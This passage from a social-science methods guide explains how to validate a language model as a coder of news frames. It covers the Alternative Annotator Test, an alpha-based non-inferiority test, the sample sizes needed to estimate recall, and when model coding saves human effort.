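The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off, such as an F1 of 0.7, which a researcher can set in advance and readers can check. But human coders don't match the majority of their colleagues perfectly, and how closely they match depends on the frame. The same cut-off can be too high for a careful coder to reach on a difficult frame and far too low for an easy one. Fang and colleagues therefore advise basing the target on what the study has to show.

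Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with people instead. Their procedure has six steps.

1. At least three people and the model code the same articles.
2. Leave out one person. For each article, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same code as the model, and what share gave the same code as the person left out.
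3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
4. Subtract the model's points from the person's for each article, and call the average difference d.
5. Test whether d is significantly below a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost. The test statistic is t = (d − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of articles.
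6. Repeat this for every person, with stricter significance levels because there are several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

With three coders and a yes-or-no frame, steps 2 to 4 reduce to counting. The model loses a point to a coder only when it disagrees with all three, and gains one only when it agrees with the other two against that coder. Suppose that, out of 100 articles, the model disagrees with all three coders on 6 and agrees with the other two against the first coder on 5. Then d is 0.01 and s is 0.33. With a margin of 0.15, t is −4.2 and the model clearly wins, although it did slightly worse than the first coder. With a margin of 0.05, t is −1.2 and it does not win.

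The margin therefore matters a great deal. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is larger for experts because they cost more and are more reliable. Their cost is a good reason to want a model, but a wrong code does the same harm to a finding no matter how much a human coder would have cost.

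The test also assumes that the panel is worth imitating. It treats the remaining coders' labels as the truth, so a model can beat inconsistent coders more easily. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human agreement and, when agreement is low, to use a smaller margin and more articles. They recommend experts where possible but also accept experienced researchers as coders, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about researchers who favour their own hypotheses.

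One of their ten datasets concerns news framing. Four trained people had answered 22 yes-or-no questions about articles on climate change, and five of six models passed the test. Llama 3.1 passed despite matching the majority code only 66 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The test pooled 2,552 article-question pairs, so a pass doesn't show that a model could replace people on any single question. When the team broke down another dataset, on images of skin lesions, by feature, the models passed on colour but did worse on shape.

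The test has a worse weakness when a frame is rare. Suppose three coders agree perfectly that the frame appears in 5 of 100 articles. A model that never records the frame loses to each coder on those five articles and ties on the other 95. With a margin of 0.15, t is −4.6, so this useless model beats all three coders. Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem and offer a weighted version in which the five framed articles count as much as the other 95 together. The average difference then becomes 0.5 and the model fails. Framing studies should normally use this version.

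Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, published in November, base their rule on Krippendorff's alpha. They calculate alpha for panels of three human codes per article, then replace one code in each panel with the model's and calculate it again. They repeat this on many random resamples of the articles. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of them, alpha falls by less than

0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

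This is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as "not worse", and it grows with human disagreement. If human alpha is 0.70, the model may lower it by up to 0.03. Because alpha corrects for chance, the model that never records the frame would fail even without special weighting. In the example with five framed articles, it would lower alpha from 1 to 0.48. The human coders don't all have to code the same articles, which helps when a large team shares the work.

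In simulations with four categories and 100 texts, Omar and colleagues accepted 88 percent of the models that were better than the human coders and fewer than 5 percent of those that were worse. With 200 texts, they accepted 98 percent of the better ones. A yes-or-no frame needs more texts. On 20 real datasets, none of them about news frames, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Picking the best prompt for each model raised this to 95, but that count includes some luck, which a fresh test would remove.

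The test is only as demanding as the human panel. Omar and colleagues recommend it wherever human alpha is at least 0.2, far below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667. At 0.2, passing shows only that the model can replace coders whose work a content analyst would reject. The panel should therefore meet the usual reliability standard first. Neither test can detect errors that people and models share, and a model can pass either one while making most of its mistakes in one newspaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest testing each domain separately, which in a framing study would mean each outlet.

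### How many test articles?

The recommended samples of 50 to 200 texts are meant for judging a model's overall performance. They give only a rough estimate of recall for a rare frame, because recall is calculated only from the articles that contain the frame. Suppose the frame is present in 10 of 100 test articles and the model finds 8. Recall is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 49 to 94 percent.

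| Framed articles in the test | Found by the model | 95% interval for recall | Test articles if one in ten carries the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 100 |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% | 300 |
| 60 | 48 | 68–88% | 600 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 1,000 |
| 250 | 200 | 75–84% | 2,500 |

The number of framed articles needed to estimate recall is roughly 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ h², where r is the expected recall and h is the acceptable error on either side. For an expected recall of 80 percent and an error of ten points, a researcher needs about 61 framed articles. Halving the error to five points takes four times as many, about 246. To estimate recall separately for five outlets, a researcher needs that many framed articles from each outlet.

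If the model gives probabilities, the researcher can reduce the amount of human coding needed by sampling more heavily from the articles that the model nearly marked as framed, because misses are likely to be concentrated there. The previous section's rules on selection probabilities and weights still apply.

### Is the model worth the effort?

The alternative is to have people code a random sample without a model. In the previous section's example of two outlets, using the corrected model reduced the human coding from about 340 articles per outlet to 200, a saving of about 280 articles in all. If the researcher used 250 other human-coded articles to develop the prompt, the saving would fall to about 30. Under the proportions that Fang and colleagues suggest, the 400 test articles would be at most 30 percent of the human-coded material, so people would have to code more than 1,300 articles,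 almost twice as many as without a model.

Development is mostly a fixed cost, so larger studies gain more. The table assumes 250 development articles and similar errors at every outlet.

| Outlets compared | Human-coded articles, no model | Human-coded articles, with a model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 680 | 650 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 3,400 | 2,250 |

These figures leave out the reliability test, which both designs need, and the experiments with names and wording, which only the model needs. A more accurate model would save more, but for a rare frame the saving could disappear, as the previous section showed.

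Researchers can't reduce the amount of human coding by showing that the model's errors are the same at both outlets and then skipping the correction, because estimating those errors is already the main source of uncertainty in the corrected gap. In the example, people would have to code at least 1,800 articles per outlet to establish that the errors distort the gap by less than two points, and with that many codes the corrected gap would itself be accurate to about two points. It is simpler to correct the result whether or not the model passes a test.

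So coding about 700 articles by hand is usually the better plan for a single comparison between two newspapers. Baumann and colleagues found that even 100 human codes, used without model codes, kept false positives to around 10 percent, though a sample that small misses many real differences. A model becomes worthwhile when a study covers many outlets or the researcher needs a code for every article, for example to find the few hundred in a large archive that deserve a close reading.
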